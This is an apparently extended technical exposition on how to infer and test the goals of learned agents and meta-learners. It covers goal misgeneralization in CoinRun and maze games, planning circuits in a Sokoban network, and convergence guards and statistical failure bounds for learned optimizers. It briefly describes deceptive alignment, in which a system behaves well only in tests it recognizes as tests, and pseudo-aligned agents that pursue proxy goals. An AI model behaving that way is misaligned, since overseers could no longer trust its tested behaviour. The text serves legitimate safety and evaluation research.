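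The hidden rules in AdA's tasks would allow a more direct test of its memory. An inspector could prepare two tasks that look identical but require different pairs of objects to create the black cube. She would let AdA discover the right pair in each task, swap the two memories and start the next trial. If AdA stores the rule and relies on it, it should now choose the wrong pair in each task. She would also need to move the objects before that trial, because otherwise AdA might only be repeating a remembered route.

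## Finding out what a meta-learner pursues during its lifetime

If an inspector found a record in AdA's memory of which objects combine into a black cube, she would know something AdA had learned but not what it was using the knowledge for. The goal AdA was given mentions a black cube, but that doesn't show that AdA is pursuing that goal. Training rewarded AdA only for what it did, and agents with different goals behave identically as long as their goals require the same actions.

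In Hubinger and colleagues' general argument, the outer loop keeps whichever weights score well on the training tasks. If those weights search over possible plans, they must also contain a criterion for choosing between plans, which no programmer specifies. The outer loop can keep any criterion that picks high-scoring plans during training, even if it would pick very different plans elsewhere. Their example is an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. It may learn to reach doors, or it may learn to reach red things, in which case it would walk past a blue door to get to a red object. They call such a system pseudo-aligned, because its inner objective agrees with the base objective only on past training data.

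They also describe a harder case, deceptive alignment, in which a system pursues the base objective only as a means to another goal. Such a system could behave well in every test it recognizes as a test.

The argument shows how a mismatch could arise, but not how often one does. It also assumes that the learned algorithm performs search, and many learned algorithms don't.

### Where a goal can sit

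The first XLand agent receives its goal as an input, so an inspector can change the goal and see whether the behaviour changes to match. Stooke and colleagues did this partway through an episode.

The bandit player has no such input and learns from the payouts which lever to favour. The inspector therefore has to change the payouts, or the memory itself, while keeping everything else the same.

If an agent heads for red things regardless of its instructions and rewards, its goal is in the slow weights. Changing its instructions or rewards would not affect that goal, so a researcher would have to build new environments or edit the weights.

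One agent can combine these cases. The bandit player learns to prefer the left lever during its lifetime, but the rule that turns payouts into preferences is in its slow weights. Suppose that during training each lever lit up whenever it paid. The outer loop could then have produced a rule that favours levers that pay or one that favours levers that light up, and both would look like learning from reward. To tell them apart, the inspector needs to test the agent on a machine where the losing lever lights up.

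### A gridworld with two possible goals

For example, suppose an agent starts in the left column of a five-by-five grid and moves one square at a time. In every training level, obstacles block all but one square of the right column, and a coin lies on that square. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the coin, which ends the level. The goals "reach the coin" and "reach the right wall" therefore give the same reward for any given path.

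Suppose an inspector considers the two goals equally likely, and assumes that an agent with either goal makes its best move 90% of the time and each of the other three moves 3.3% of the time. After a million training levels, she still considers the goals equally likely, because both predict every move equally well.

She now builds a test level. The gap in the right column is in the middle row, and the agent starts at the left end of that row, four squares from the right wall. The coin is in the top left corner, two squares above the agent. An agent trying to reach the wall would move right with a probability of 90%, and one trying to reach the coin would do so with a probability of 3.3%, so a single move to the right favors "reach the right wall" over "reach the coin" by a factor of 27. If she had put the coin in the middle of the row, an agent heading for the wall would have picked it up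 by accident.

Even the good test level leaves other explanations open. The agent may have learned to keep moving right, or to go through gaps. It may also be looking for the coin but fail to recognize it in a new place, and expect it in its usual place at the right wall. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) cite a proof that such mistaken beliefs strictly limit what anyone can infer about goals from behaviour. But they also cite a result showing that an experimenter who can design the environments could in principle identify the goal of an agent that sees everything, always acts optimally and generalizes perfectly. They consider these assumptions unlikely to hold for agents built from language models.

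### Experiments on goal misgeneralization

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports tests like this of agents in simple video games. The agents were networks without memory, so whatever they pursued was encoded in their slow weights.

| Game | Training levels | Test levels | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin at the right end | Coin anywhere | Usually ignored the coin and ran to the right end |
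| Maze with cheese | Cheese in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the top right corner |
| Maze with a line | Reward for reaching a yellow line | A red line and a yellow gem | Chose the gem 89% of the time (102 runs) |
| Keys and chests | More chests than keys, with a reward for opening chests | More keys than chests | Collected every key before opening the last chest |

The agents kept their skills in these tests; the CoinRun agent, for example, still dodged enemies and obstacles on its way to the wrong place. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. They consider it potentially more dangerous than a loss of skill, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can do more harm than one that gets stuck. The maze with a line is a less clear failure, since nothing in training indicated whether colour or shape mattered.

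Varying the training levels helped, but the maze needed more variation than CoinRun. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to seek coins anywhere. In the maze, the agent kept using location as a guide until the cheese could appear in a fairly large region around the corner.

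The CoinRun agent was trained with an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward, and the two turned out to have learned different wrong goals. The critic's estimates were highest at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no detectable difference. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, so an actor with the same goal should have stopped there. Instead, the agent went through the wall and kept moving right all 114 times it got that far. An inspector who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

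A low score on a new level can also mean that the agent has broken down. To tell the difference, Langosco and colleagues tested whether an agent's path in a small gridworld was better explained by the agent heading for some square or by it following an arbitrary fixed policy. A path to the goal's old position had a negative log-probability of 14.1 under the first explanation and 30 under the second, so the path was about 8 million times more likely under the first. For an agent that had memorized its moves and got stuck, the values were 72 and 69, which favours the second. The method requires a list of possible goals, and the researchers acknowledge that it quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

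Later researchers have looked for remedies less dependent on chance variation in the training levels. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that kept learning on the test levels, where it received no reward, and reports that it generalized to the coin. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training for the smallest worst-case regret, and argues that this is necessary to prevent misgeneralization under every possible change of levels. In the gridworld above, an agent heading for the wall has no regret on the usual levels but a large regret on any level where its path misses the coin, so this training would concentrate on those rare levels. The method can't help if the designers' level generator never produces such a level.

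Langosco and colleagues say they did not demonstrate mesa-optimization, because an agent can run to the right without searching through plans. Researchers have to examine an agent's internal computations to find out whether it searches.

### Finding a plan in a Sokoban agent

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target square. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines a recurrent network that learned the game from reward alone. Its designers gave it neither a model of the game nor a planning procedure. Each of its three layers updates its memory three times before every move. Each layer's memory is laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for each square.

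The inspection had four steps:

1. **Probe for planned moves.** For every square, one linear probe guessed whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Another guessed from which side the agent would next step onto it. Probes that read the network's memory did far better than probes that read the board itself, which suggests that the network had worked out the moves and the probes hadn't.
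2. **Check that plans form before the agent acts.** The researchers held the agent still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra updates. With each update, the probes' readings tended to become better predictions of what the agent went on to do. In individual levels, routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, and changed when they ran into an obstacle.
3. **Alter the plan.** The researchers built levels with a short route and a long one, on which the agent normally takes the short one. They then added the probe's direction for "never" to the memory at squares on the short route, and the direction of the first move to the start of the long route.
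4. **Measure whether behaviour follows.** They counted how often the agent solved the level by the long route, and compared this with adding random directions of similar size.

There were 200 levels with two routes for the agent and 200 with two routes for a box.

| Layer altered | Agent took the long route | With random directions | Box took the long route | With random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
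| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random directions worked surprisingly often, and their success varied widely. The real directions still did much better, especially in the third layer.

These were simple levels made for the purpose. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) tested a similar network on hard levels from a standard collection. A probe predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. When the researchers altered the network's memory to make a box move in a chosen direction, the box did so 49.3% of the time. The figure rose to 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success in any of them. The interventions often failed when the push would have left a box stuck, and once the researchers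 stopped intervening, the network usually found and followed a better plan.

The plan also explained behaviour that would mislead someone who only watched the agent. The agent sometimes walked in a circle before touching any box, which made it look indifferent to the 0.1 penalty for each step. Taufeeque and colleagues found that its plans were worse than usual at the start of these circles and improved faster during them. Making the agent wait six steps before moving removed about 75% of the early circles. The agent was evidently using the time to plan, which can be worth the penalty when a wrong push makes the level unsolvable.

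### Reading the planning algorithm from the weights

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) went on to examine how the same kind of network builds its plans. Each layer's memory has 32 channels, each holding one number per square. They inspected all 96 channels and found 59 that mark routes. For example, a high number in a "right" channel means a box or the agent will move right from that square.

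Erasing what these 59 channels carried over from earlier updates lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, but doing it to 37 randomly chosen route channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference. Directly editing the box channels changed the agent's move in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for the earlier probe. For the channels that mark the agent's own route, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. The researchers conclude that the probes had partly relied on channels that merely correlate with the plan.

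The weights between channels show how a route grows. Some weights copy activity from one square to the next in the channel's direction, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Obstacles produce negative activity, which travels back along a route and erases it. When two routes compete for the same box, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains. To test this account, the researchers multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4. The network, which had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, then solved a 40-by-40 level. They found the main mechanisms in four other training runs, although 21 channels remain unexplained.

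### The criterion for choosing a plan

Taufeeque and colleagues consider this network proof that agentic mesa-optimizers exist. In their view, the activity in the route channels works as a learned value function, which differs harmlessly from the training reward. The reward deducts 0.4 for a 4-step route and 0.8 for an 8-step route, but the route channels contain no such difference. The network still prefers short routes because they connect sooner. If a route grows by one square per update from each end, the 4-step route connects box and target after two updates and the 8-step route after four, by which time the shorter route has begun to suppress the longer one. The researchers used this insight to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

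There is strong evidence that a plan guides the network's behaviour, but weaker evidence that the network represents an objective and searches with it, as Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires. The preference for short routes comes from a race between routes, and no score for route length appears in the route channels. In 2024, an overlapping group of researchers looked for a value attached to each plan, found none, and concluded with low confidence that the network does not compare plans by their predicted value. The later study calls the activity in the route channels a learned value function because it spreads along routes and determines which one wins, but acknowledges that it differs from a typical value function in important ways, including built-in biases in how routes compete.

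Altering a route in the memory doesn't test the criterion either, because it changes the plan directly. An inspector could instead alter what counts as a destination. Several channels mark the positions of targets, so she could erase the mark at a real target and write one at an empty square, leaving the route channels alone. If new routes then grew towards the empty square, she would have found which channels supply the plan's destination.

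In Sokoban, boxes belong on targets in every level, so the outer loop could store this permanently in the slow weights, but a meta-learner may have to find out in each lifetime which goals are worth reaching. Suppose a version of the game has red and blue targets, only one colour earns a reward, and that colour changes from lifetime to lifetime. The memory now has to hold both the rewarded colour and a plan based on it. An inspector could let the agent discover the rewarded colour in two lifetimes, one with red and one with blue, and then start the same new level in both. Using probes for the colour and the plan, she would swap only the part of the memory that encodes the colour. If the network uses that part to choose its goal, it should rebuild its routes towards the other colour before the agent moves, and it shouldn't return to the old plan as the Sokoban network usually did.

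The rewards within a lifetime can also be ambiguous. If the first reward comes from a red target on the left side of the board, both "red" and "left" explain it. Which one the agent then pursues depends on the prior it learned in the outer loop, and may change after the next reward. The inspector would therefore have to repeat the test after different histories and at different points in the lifetime, whereas a single set of tests can cover a goal that never changes.

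### Whether there is a single goal to find

It is reasonable to think that inner objectives can be recovered. If a network chooses between plans, something in it must determine which one it picks, and an inspector can look for that by intervening on the network. In the simplest networks that perform in-context gradient descent, researchers have read an objective directly from the weights. In the Sokoban studies, researchers went from probing a recurrent network to giving an account of its weights within about a year.

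The opposing view is that many systems have several tendencies that look like one goal only under familiar conditions. CoinRun's actor and critic differed in this way, and part of the Sokoban network's preference comes from timing. Arghal and colleagues found something similar in GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI. They told it to walk to a goal square in a grid that it could see in full. It did equally well when they rotated or mirrored the grid, and it succeeded every time when it had to fetch a key to open a door. But when they removed the door and left the key, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs. When two paths were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs.

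This suggests that the model tends to move towards keys as well as the stated goal. The tendency is modest, since 97.2% of its moves in the grids without a door were still optimal. Of the other moves, 75% went towards the key, but it is hard to know how many would have done so by chance without a comparison to the same grids with no key. Probes showed that the model had a rough internal map of where it and the goal were, and that its moves were broadly consistent with this map. An inspector can use such a map to tell whether a model moves away from the goal because it has the goal's location wrong or because it tends to go somewhere else.

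*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a measure that separates motivation from ability. It compares an agent's performance with what it could achieve by fully using its skills. A score of 1 means full use, and 0 means random performance. Suppose a model solves 50% of tasks, random play would solve 20%, and tests of the separate skills imply that the model could solve 80%. On a linear scale, its score is $(50-20)/(80-20)=0.5$. Someone must name the task first, so the measure can show how fully a system pursues a given goal but can't discover an unknown one.

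In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that any such measure can be objective. Under one definition they discuss, a mouse in a maze pursues cheese to the extent that this goal predicts its moves. If there is no cheese, every move is equally good, and wandering looks the same as searching. Even with cheese present, the mouse may be after that particular piece, any cheese, or anything that relieves hunger, and the goal can always be described in more detail. Examining the mouse's internal states doesn't remove the problem, because someone still has to decide which goal a state stands for.

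This is a good objection to giving a system a single score or naming its one true goal. It is a weaker objection to the experiments above, which compared particular goals in situations where they predict different actions. An inspector doesn't have to decide whether the mouse pursues cheese or food in general if its mazes will only ever contain cheese. If someone may later put bread in them, she can first test how the mouse responds to bread.

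## Guaranteeing convergence by adding a fallback to a learned optimizer

An engineer can guarantee some properties of a learned algorithm without knowing how it works or what it optimizes for. For a learned optimizer, one such property is convergence, meaning that the training loss eventually approaches its minimum. The engineer checks each step the optimizer proposes and replaces any that fails with a step from a hand-written method that has a known convergence guarantee.

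### Checking the residual

*Safeguarded Learned Convex Optimization* (Heaton, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduces such a guard for convex problems, in which every local minimum is also a global one. Its fallback is a function $T$ that performs one step of a standard method, such as gradient descent. The residual, $\|x-T(x)\|$, is the distance the fallback would move from $x$. It is zero at a solution and positive everywhere else, and the engineer can compute it without knowing the solution. For gradient descent, it is the step size times the length of the gradient.

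The algorithm works as follows:

1. Set a reference value $m$ to the residual at the starting point.
2. Let the learned optimizer propose a new point $y$.
3. If the residual at $y$ is at most $cm$, where $c$ is a fixed number below 1, such as 0.99, move to $y$.
4. Otherwise, discard $y$ and move to $T(x)$.
5. If the residual at the new point is at most $cm$, update $m$. Then return to step 2.

Heaton and colleagues give several rules for updating $m$. The rules either shrink $m$ by a fixed factor or set it to the latest residual that passed the test, an average of such residuals, or the largest of the last few. Under most of these rules, $m$ lags behind the current residual, so the residual can rise for a while without triggering the fallback.

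The proof requires $T$ to be "averaged", which means that it is a weighted average of the identity map and a map that never moves two points further apart. A fallback step then never increases the distance to any solution, and applying $T$ repeatedly always converges to a solution. The proof also assumes that the residual grows without limit far from the origin, so points with small residuals all lie in a bounded region.

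If the learned optimizer passes the check only finitely many times, the algorithm eventually uses only the fallback, which converges. If it passes infinitely many times, the update rules force $m$ to zero, and the residuals at the accepted points go to zero with it. In a bounded region, a tiny residual means the point is close to a solution, and any fallback steps in between can't increase the distance. The proof doesn't depend on how the optimizer chooses its proposals, so it holds even for an optimizer that proposes points at random.

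The guarantee doesn't cover how long convergence takes. For the moving-average rule, which gives the newest residual a weight $\theta$, the printed proof has each qualifying step multiplying $m$ by at most $\theta(1-c)$, but the algebra gives $1-\theta(1-c)$. With $\theta=0.25$ and $c=0.99$, the guaranteed factor is therefore 0.9975 rather than 0.0025. Convergence still follows, but in the worst case $m$ takes about 920 qualifying steps to fall tenfold.

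### Comparing losses

Vítků, Prémont-Schwarz and Feyereisl (2022), in *A Simple Guard for Learned Optimizers*, propose a simpler check. The learned optimizer and the fallback each take a step from the same point, and the guard keeps whichever result has the lower loss.

To see why this works, suppose the loss $f$ is $L$-smooth, which means that its gradient changes by at most $L$ times the distance moved. Then for any two points,

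$$f(y)\le f(x)+\nabla f(x)\cdot(y-x)+\tfrac{L}{2}\|y-x\|^2.$$

The fallback is a gradient step of size $\alpha/L$, which leads to $z=x-\tfrac{\alpha}{L}\nabla f(x)$. Putting $z$ in place of $y$ gives the descent inequality:

$$f(z)\le f(x)-\frac{\alpha}{L}\Big(1-\frac{\alpha}{2}\Big)\|\nabla f(x)\|^2.$$

For $\alpha$ between 0 and 2, the fallback step lowers the loss whenever the gradient isn't zero. The guard accepts a learned step only if its loss is below $f(z)$, the loss after the fallback step, so every step lowers the loss by at least as much as the fallback would.

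A steady decrease isn't enough to reach the minimum. If the loss can't fall forever, the inequality forces the gradients to zero, but they are also zero at saddle points and poor local minima. A further condition, named after Polyak and Łojasiewicz, rules these out:

$$f(x)-f^*\le\frac{1}{2\mu}\|\nabla f(x)\|^2,$$

where $f^*$ is the minimum loss and $\mu$ is a positive constant. Under this condition, the gradient can be small only where the loss is close to its minimum. Combining the two inequalities gives

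$$f(x_{k+1})-f^*\le\Big[1-\frac{2\mu\alpha}{L}\Big(1-\frac{\alpha}{2}\Big)\Big]\big(f(x_k)-f^*\big),$$

so the excess loss shrinks by at least a constant factor at every step. Vítků and colleagues print $\alpha/(2\mu L)$ in place of $2\mu\alpha/L$, which promises far too fast a rate when $\mu$ is small, but their conclusion that the method converges is still correct.

For $f(x)=x^2/2$, both $L$ and $\mu$ are 1. With $\alpha=0.5$, the fallback moves from $x=1$ to $0.5$ and lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0.125, matching the formula's factor of 0.25. A learned proposal of $x=-1.5$ would raise the loss to 1.125, so the guard rejects it. The table compares this guard with the residual guard on the first step. The residual is $0.5|x|$, so the residual guard with $c=0.99$ accepts any point with a residual of at most 0.495.

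| Proposal | Loss | Loss guard | Residual | Residual guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.08 | accepts | 0.20 | accepts |
| −0.9 | 0.405 | refuses | 0.45 | accepts |
| −1.5 | 1.125 | refuses | 0.75 | refuses |

The loss guard is stricter here because a proposal has to beat the fallback, while the residual guard requires only a slight improvement on the reference value.

The two checks also differ in how much computation and time they need. The residual guard has to compute a gradient at the proposed point, and it can't start until the learned optimizer has finished. The loss guard needs only two loss values, which take less computation than gradients and can be computed in parallel. In practice, however, Vítků and colleagues let both optimizers take ten steps before comparing them, so each optimizer needs its own gradients and the guard discards half of them. This version saves waiting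 time but not necessarily total computation.

The proof for the loss guard covers smooth, strongly convex losses without constraints. The residual guard covers a wider range of convex problems, including constrained ones, where a point can have a low loss only because it breaks a constraint. Vítků and colleagues also say that without convexity the method converges to a local minimum, but the descent inequality shows only that the gradients approach zero.

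### Experiments on familiar and unfamiliar problems

Heaton and colleagues tested their guard on four kinds of problem. In one, the optimizer had to recover a list of 500 numbers, most of them zero, from 250 noisy measurements. About 10% of the numbers were non-zero in training, compared with 20% in the unfamiliar test problems, where the non-zero numbers also varied more. On the unfamiliar problems, the unguarded optimizer diverged, while the guarded one converged and used the fallback only at steps 2, 7 and 12.

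On a related problem, the guard used the fallback in about half of the unfamiliar test cases at step 3 and in none at step 7. An optimizer trained to remove Gaussian noise from images needed the fallback intermittently after step 2 when the images had black and white specks instead. For non-negative least squares, the learned updates worked so well on unfamiliar problems that the guard never used the fallback. On familiar problems, the learned optimizers for three of the four tasks reduced computation by several orders of magnitude.

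Vítků and colleagues trained a small LSTM optimizer to train a neural network with one hidden layer of 20 neurons on handwritten digits. The optimizer's own training used runs of 100 steps. On the same task, the unguarded optimizer was fastest at first but began to diverge after about 1,000 steps. With the loss guard, it kept its early speed and then switched to the fallback, gradient descent without momentum. Heaton and colleagues' guard also prevented the divergence but lost much of the speed advantage in the first 100 steps.

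On a task of separating two spirals of points, gradient descent got stuck, but the loss-guarded optimizer didn't, and after 50,000 steps its loss was much lower than that of either component alone. When the researchers replaced the small network with convolutional ones, the learned optimizer diverged quickly, so the loss-guarded optimizer relied on the fallback and did about as well as gradient descent.

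Heaton and colleagues' guard diverged in these convolutional tests, and on a subset of ImageNet its loss became an invalid number. Searching over the guard's settings did not fix the problem on the digits task. These results don't contradict their theorem, which covers convex problems, but they show that the guarantee is of little use for non-convex ones.

These experiments show that the loss guard usually picks the better of its two components. They are weaker evidence for using the combination, because plain Adam did better in the long run in many of the tests. The researchers got better results on the spirals with Adam as the fallback, but the guard is guaranteed to converge only if the fallback is. The fallback also has to be stable in practice. In early tests with a convolutional network, the researchers gave the fallback too high a learning rate, and the loss exploded when the guard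 switched to it.

### Strict, loose and noisy checks

Some good optimizers raise the loss on the way to a better result, so checking the loss after every step can remove their advantage. Suppose the loss is $f(a,b)=\tfrac12a^2+\tfrac1{20}b^2$ and training starts at $(1,1)$, with a loss of 0.55. A gradient step of size 10 leads to $(-9,0)$ and raises the loss to 40.5. A second step of size 1 then reaches the minimum at $(0,0)$. A guard that checks every step rejects the first one, while a guard that compares losses after every two steps accepts both. Vítků and colleagues let their optimizers take ten steps at a time for a similar reason. Their learned optimizer typically first raised the loss considerably, and they observed that it needed this phase to work.

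Sambharya, Bok and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Acceleration Algorithms for Fast Parametric Convex Optimization with Certified Robustness*, measured how much a guard slows a learned optimizer when recovering sparse signals. Gradient steps with learned step sizes took 28 iterations without a guard and 29 with one to bring the loss within 0.001 of the minimum, while Nesterov's method, a standard form of momentum, took 42. To get within 0.0001, the learned method took 36 iterations without a guard and 50 with one, while Nesterov's method took 60, so the guard removed more than half of the learned method's advantage at this higher accuracy.

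A loose check avoids this problem, but it also allows long detours. Heaton and colleagues warn that if the reference value lags too far behind, the guarded optimizer may oscillate and converge too slowly. They suggest training the optimizer without a guard and then choosing the guard's settings on separate validation problems. Those settings may be too strict or too loose for unfamiliar problems, where the guard matters most.

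Noise can also make the guard pick the wrong candidate. Vítků and colleagues estimated each loss from ten small batches of training data. Near a minimum, the two candidates have almost the same loss. Suppose the true difference is 0.001 and the measured difference varies between batches with a standard deviation of 0.01. The average over ten batches has a standard error of about 0.003, so the guard often picks the wrong candidate. Over 2,000 batches, the standard error is about 0.0002, and the guard nearly always picks the right one.

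Something like this seems to have happened in the task of separating two circles of points. The guarded optimizer started to diverge after about 20,000 steps, but did not when the researchers used 2,000 steps and 2,000 batches per comparison instead of ten of each. Larger comparisons also fixed two other runs. The guarded optimizer also diverged badly after 100,000 steps on a convolutional network for handwritten digits, while switching rapidly between its components. The researchers do not report rerunning that case with larger comparisons.

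Their theorem for noisy gradients also requires the fallback's step size to shrink in proportion to $1/t$, where $t$ is the step number. In the experiments, it eventually shrank faster, roughly as $1/t^{1.5}$. Step sizes that shrink this fast have a finite sum, so the fallback could stop short of the minimum even if every comparison were correct. The guarantee therefore doesn't strictly apply to the optimizer they tested.

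### Optimizers that converge by construction

Designers can also restrict the learned optimizer so that it doesn't need a fallback. Sambharya and colleagues learn only a step size and a momentum value for each iteration. For any given values, they can solve a separate optimization problem to find how badly the whole sequence of iterations could do on any function in a broad class, such as all convex functions with a given smoothness. They penalize this worst case during training. Individual steps can still raise the loss, because the calculation covers only the sequence as a whole.

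On the sparse-signal task, the certified version got within 0.0001 of the minimum in 29 iterations, compared with 22 for the same design without the penalty. When the researchers tripled the variance of the signals' non-zero entries, the uncertified version's error grew by at least eight orders of magnitude, while the certified version's error after 30 iterations was one-sixth that of Nesterov's method. The guarantee applies after a stated number of iterations, which is more useful than a promise of eventual convergence for a controller with milliseconds to act. But the certified worst case was ten times that of Nesterov's method, and the calculation behind the guarantee grows with the number of iterations.

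Martin, Manchester and Furieri (2025), in *Learning to Optimize with Guarantees*, allow much more freedom. They add a learned term $v_t$ to each step of a standard method. An LSTM chooses the term's direction, while a formula caps its size and makes the cap shrink over time. Suppose the standard method multiplies the distance to the solution, $\delta_t$, by at most $\gamma<1$ at every step, and the added term is never larger than $C\gamma^t$. Then

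$$\delta_{t+1}\le\gamma\,\delta_t+C\gamma^t,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta_t\le\gamma^t\Big(\delta_0+\frac{Ct}{\gamma}\Big).$$

For $f(x)=x^2/2$ with $\gamma=0.5$ and $C=2$, starting at $x=1$, the first step could go to $0.5-2=-1.5$, the move that both guards rejected. After 20 steps, the distance to the minimum is still at most 0.00008, compared with 0.000001 for the standard method alone. The LSTM can therefore deviate far from the standard method early on but only very slightly later.

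Conversely, Martin and colleagues prove that if the standard method is suitably smooth, every algorithm that converges at the rate $\gamma$ and whose steps shrink at the same rate has this form. The restriction therefore doesn't exclude any such algorithm, though training isn't guaranteed to find a good one. Nesterov's method sometimes moves away from the solution, so they allow additions to it only every few steps and accept a slightly slower guaranteed rate.

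The researchers tested the design on systems of linear equations that are very hard to solve accurately. The learned optimizer first moved uphill, which built up momentum, and then made faster early progress than Nesterov's method. They trained it on runs of 10,000 steps. Without the cap, training was so unstable that they could use only 30 steps, and the resulting optimizer could diverge in longer runs even on problems like those in training.

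The theory covers few neural networks, because it requires a loss for which the standard method already converges at a known rate. Martin and colleagues describe an earlier design by two of their group. The earlier design guarantees convergence for smooth non-convex losses, but only to points where the gradient is zero. It outperformed a carefully tuned Adam at training neural networks.

Other recent designs have narrower guarantees. *A Trainable Optimizer* (Wang and Klabjan, 2025) proves that an optimizer with a learned linear approximation of the full gradient converges as fast as ordinary stochastic gradient descent, with less variance. *Learning Provably Improves the Convergence of Gradient Descent* (2025) proves that training a step-size rule can speed up gradient descent, but the proof relies on very wide networks and a special initialization. *Data-Driven Performance Guarantees for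 Classical and Learned Optimizers* (2024) takes a statistical approach that works with any existing learned optimizer.

### Which minimum the optimizer reaches

Even a perfect guarantee of convergence doesn't determine how the trained network will behave on new inputs. In the earlier example of a model $y=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ with one data point, $x=(1,1)$ and $y=1$, any weights that add up to 1 fit perfectly. Starting from $(0,0)$, gradient descent approaches $(0.5,0.5)$. If a learned optimizer proposes $(10,-9)$, both guards accept it because the loss and the residual are zero there. For the new input $(1,-1)$, the model with weights $(0.5,0.5)$ predicts 0, and the model with weights $(10,-9)$ predicts 19.

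If the loss has only one minimum, every optimizer that converges to a minimum reaches the same one. Vítků and colleagues point out that adding a penalty on large weights makes any convex loss strongly convex, which leaves a single minimum. In this example, the penalty would favour equal weights. But the penalty doesn't make a neural network's loss convex, and many different networks can fit the training data equally well.

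A guard that compares training losses can't distinguish between solutions with the same training loss, just as the training rewards in CoinRun couldn't distinguish chasing the coin from running to the right. So even with the guard, an optimizer that nobody has inspected can determine which of these solutions the network learns.

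## Bounding how often a learned algorithm fails

A guard can protect a learned optimizer by computing the training loss and rejecting bad steps. This doesn't work for the bandit player, because nobody knows whether a lever will pay out until the network pulls it. Even without a fallback, an engineer can still bound how often a learned algorithm fails.

### Counting failures

The simplest method is to freeze the algorithm, draw new problems at random and count the failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 independent problems is $(1-p)^{1000}$, which is about 5% for $p=0.3\%$. An engineer who sees no failures can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.3%. If there are no failures in $N$ problems, the 95% upper bound is roughly $3/N$.

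The calculation doesn't depend on how the algorithm works. For the bandit player, each problem is a lifetime on a new machine, and a failure could be regret above some limit. If the player didn't fail on any of 300 machines, its failure rate would be below 1%. But a rate of 0.3% would still mean 3,000 failures in a million uses. To lower the bound to one in a million, the engineer would need about three million tests without a failure.

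She also has to choose the algorithm and define failure before she draws the problems. If she tests 20 checkpoints on the same 1,000 problems and picks one that never failed, the limit doubles to 0.6%, because each checkpoint had its own chance of passing by luck.

In *Data-Driven Performance Guarantees for Classical and Learned Optimizers*, Sambharya and Stellato use a similar bound for hand-written optimizers, which also covers tests with some failures. At the 99.99% confidence they chose, an optimizer that never fails in testing has a failure rate of at most 63% if it was tested on 10 problems, 9.4% if on 100 and 1% if on 1,000.

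One of their tasks was to sharpen blurred images. On 90% of images, the optimizer came within a set tolerance after 285 steps. With 1,000 sample images, the bound guaranteed the same result after 362 steps, while their estimate of the worst-case guarantee was 80,932 steps. The worst-case guarantee covers every image, whereas the 362-step bound does not limit how poor the results could be on the remaining 10%.

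### PAC-Bayes bounds

Counting failures on the training problems would be misleading, because training selects weights that do well on exactly those problems. PAC-Bayes bounds correct for this. Before training, the engineer chooses a prior, such as a bell curve for each weight. Training shifts and reshapes these curves, and the optimizer then draws its weights at random from them. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of $N$ training problems,

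$$\mathrm{kl}(\hat R\,\|\,R)\;\le\;\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0)+\ln(N/\delta)}{N}.$$

Here $\hat R$ is the failure rate on the training problems, $R$ is the failure rate on new ones, and kl is the KL divergence between Bernoulli distributions with means $\hat R$ and $R$. On the right-hand side, $P_0$ is the prior over the weights and $P$ is their distribution after training. The bound allows a larger gap between the two failure rates when training moves the weights further from the prior.

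Moving the centre of a weight's bell curve by $c$ standard deviations, without changing its width, adds $c^2/2$ to the penalty. Suppose an optimizer has no failures on 50,000 training problems, and $\delta=0.0001$. If it has 20 weights that each move by five standard deviations, the penalty is 250 and the bound on its failure rate is 0.5%. If it has 3.9 million weights that each move by only a fifth of a standard deviation, the penalty is about 79,000 and the bound is 79%.

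Sambharya and Stellato trained optimizers to minimize a version of this bound. After training, they drew thousands of sets of weights, ran each on the training problems, and accounted for the sampling error in the final guarantee. In one task, the optimizers had ten steps to recover a sparse list of 512 numbers. The table gives, in decibels, the error that 90% of problems stayed below. At 0 dB the error is as large as the signal, and at −30 dB the squared error is a thousandth of the squared signal.

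| Optimizer | Learned weights | Observed error (dB) | Guaranteed error (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALISTA | 20 | −29.5 | −25 |
| GLISTA | 50 | −41.0 | −39 |
| TiLISTA | 131,092 | −30.3 | −28 |
| LISTA | 3,932,170 | −1.3 | 0 |

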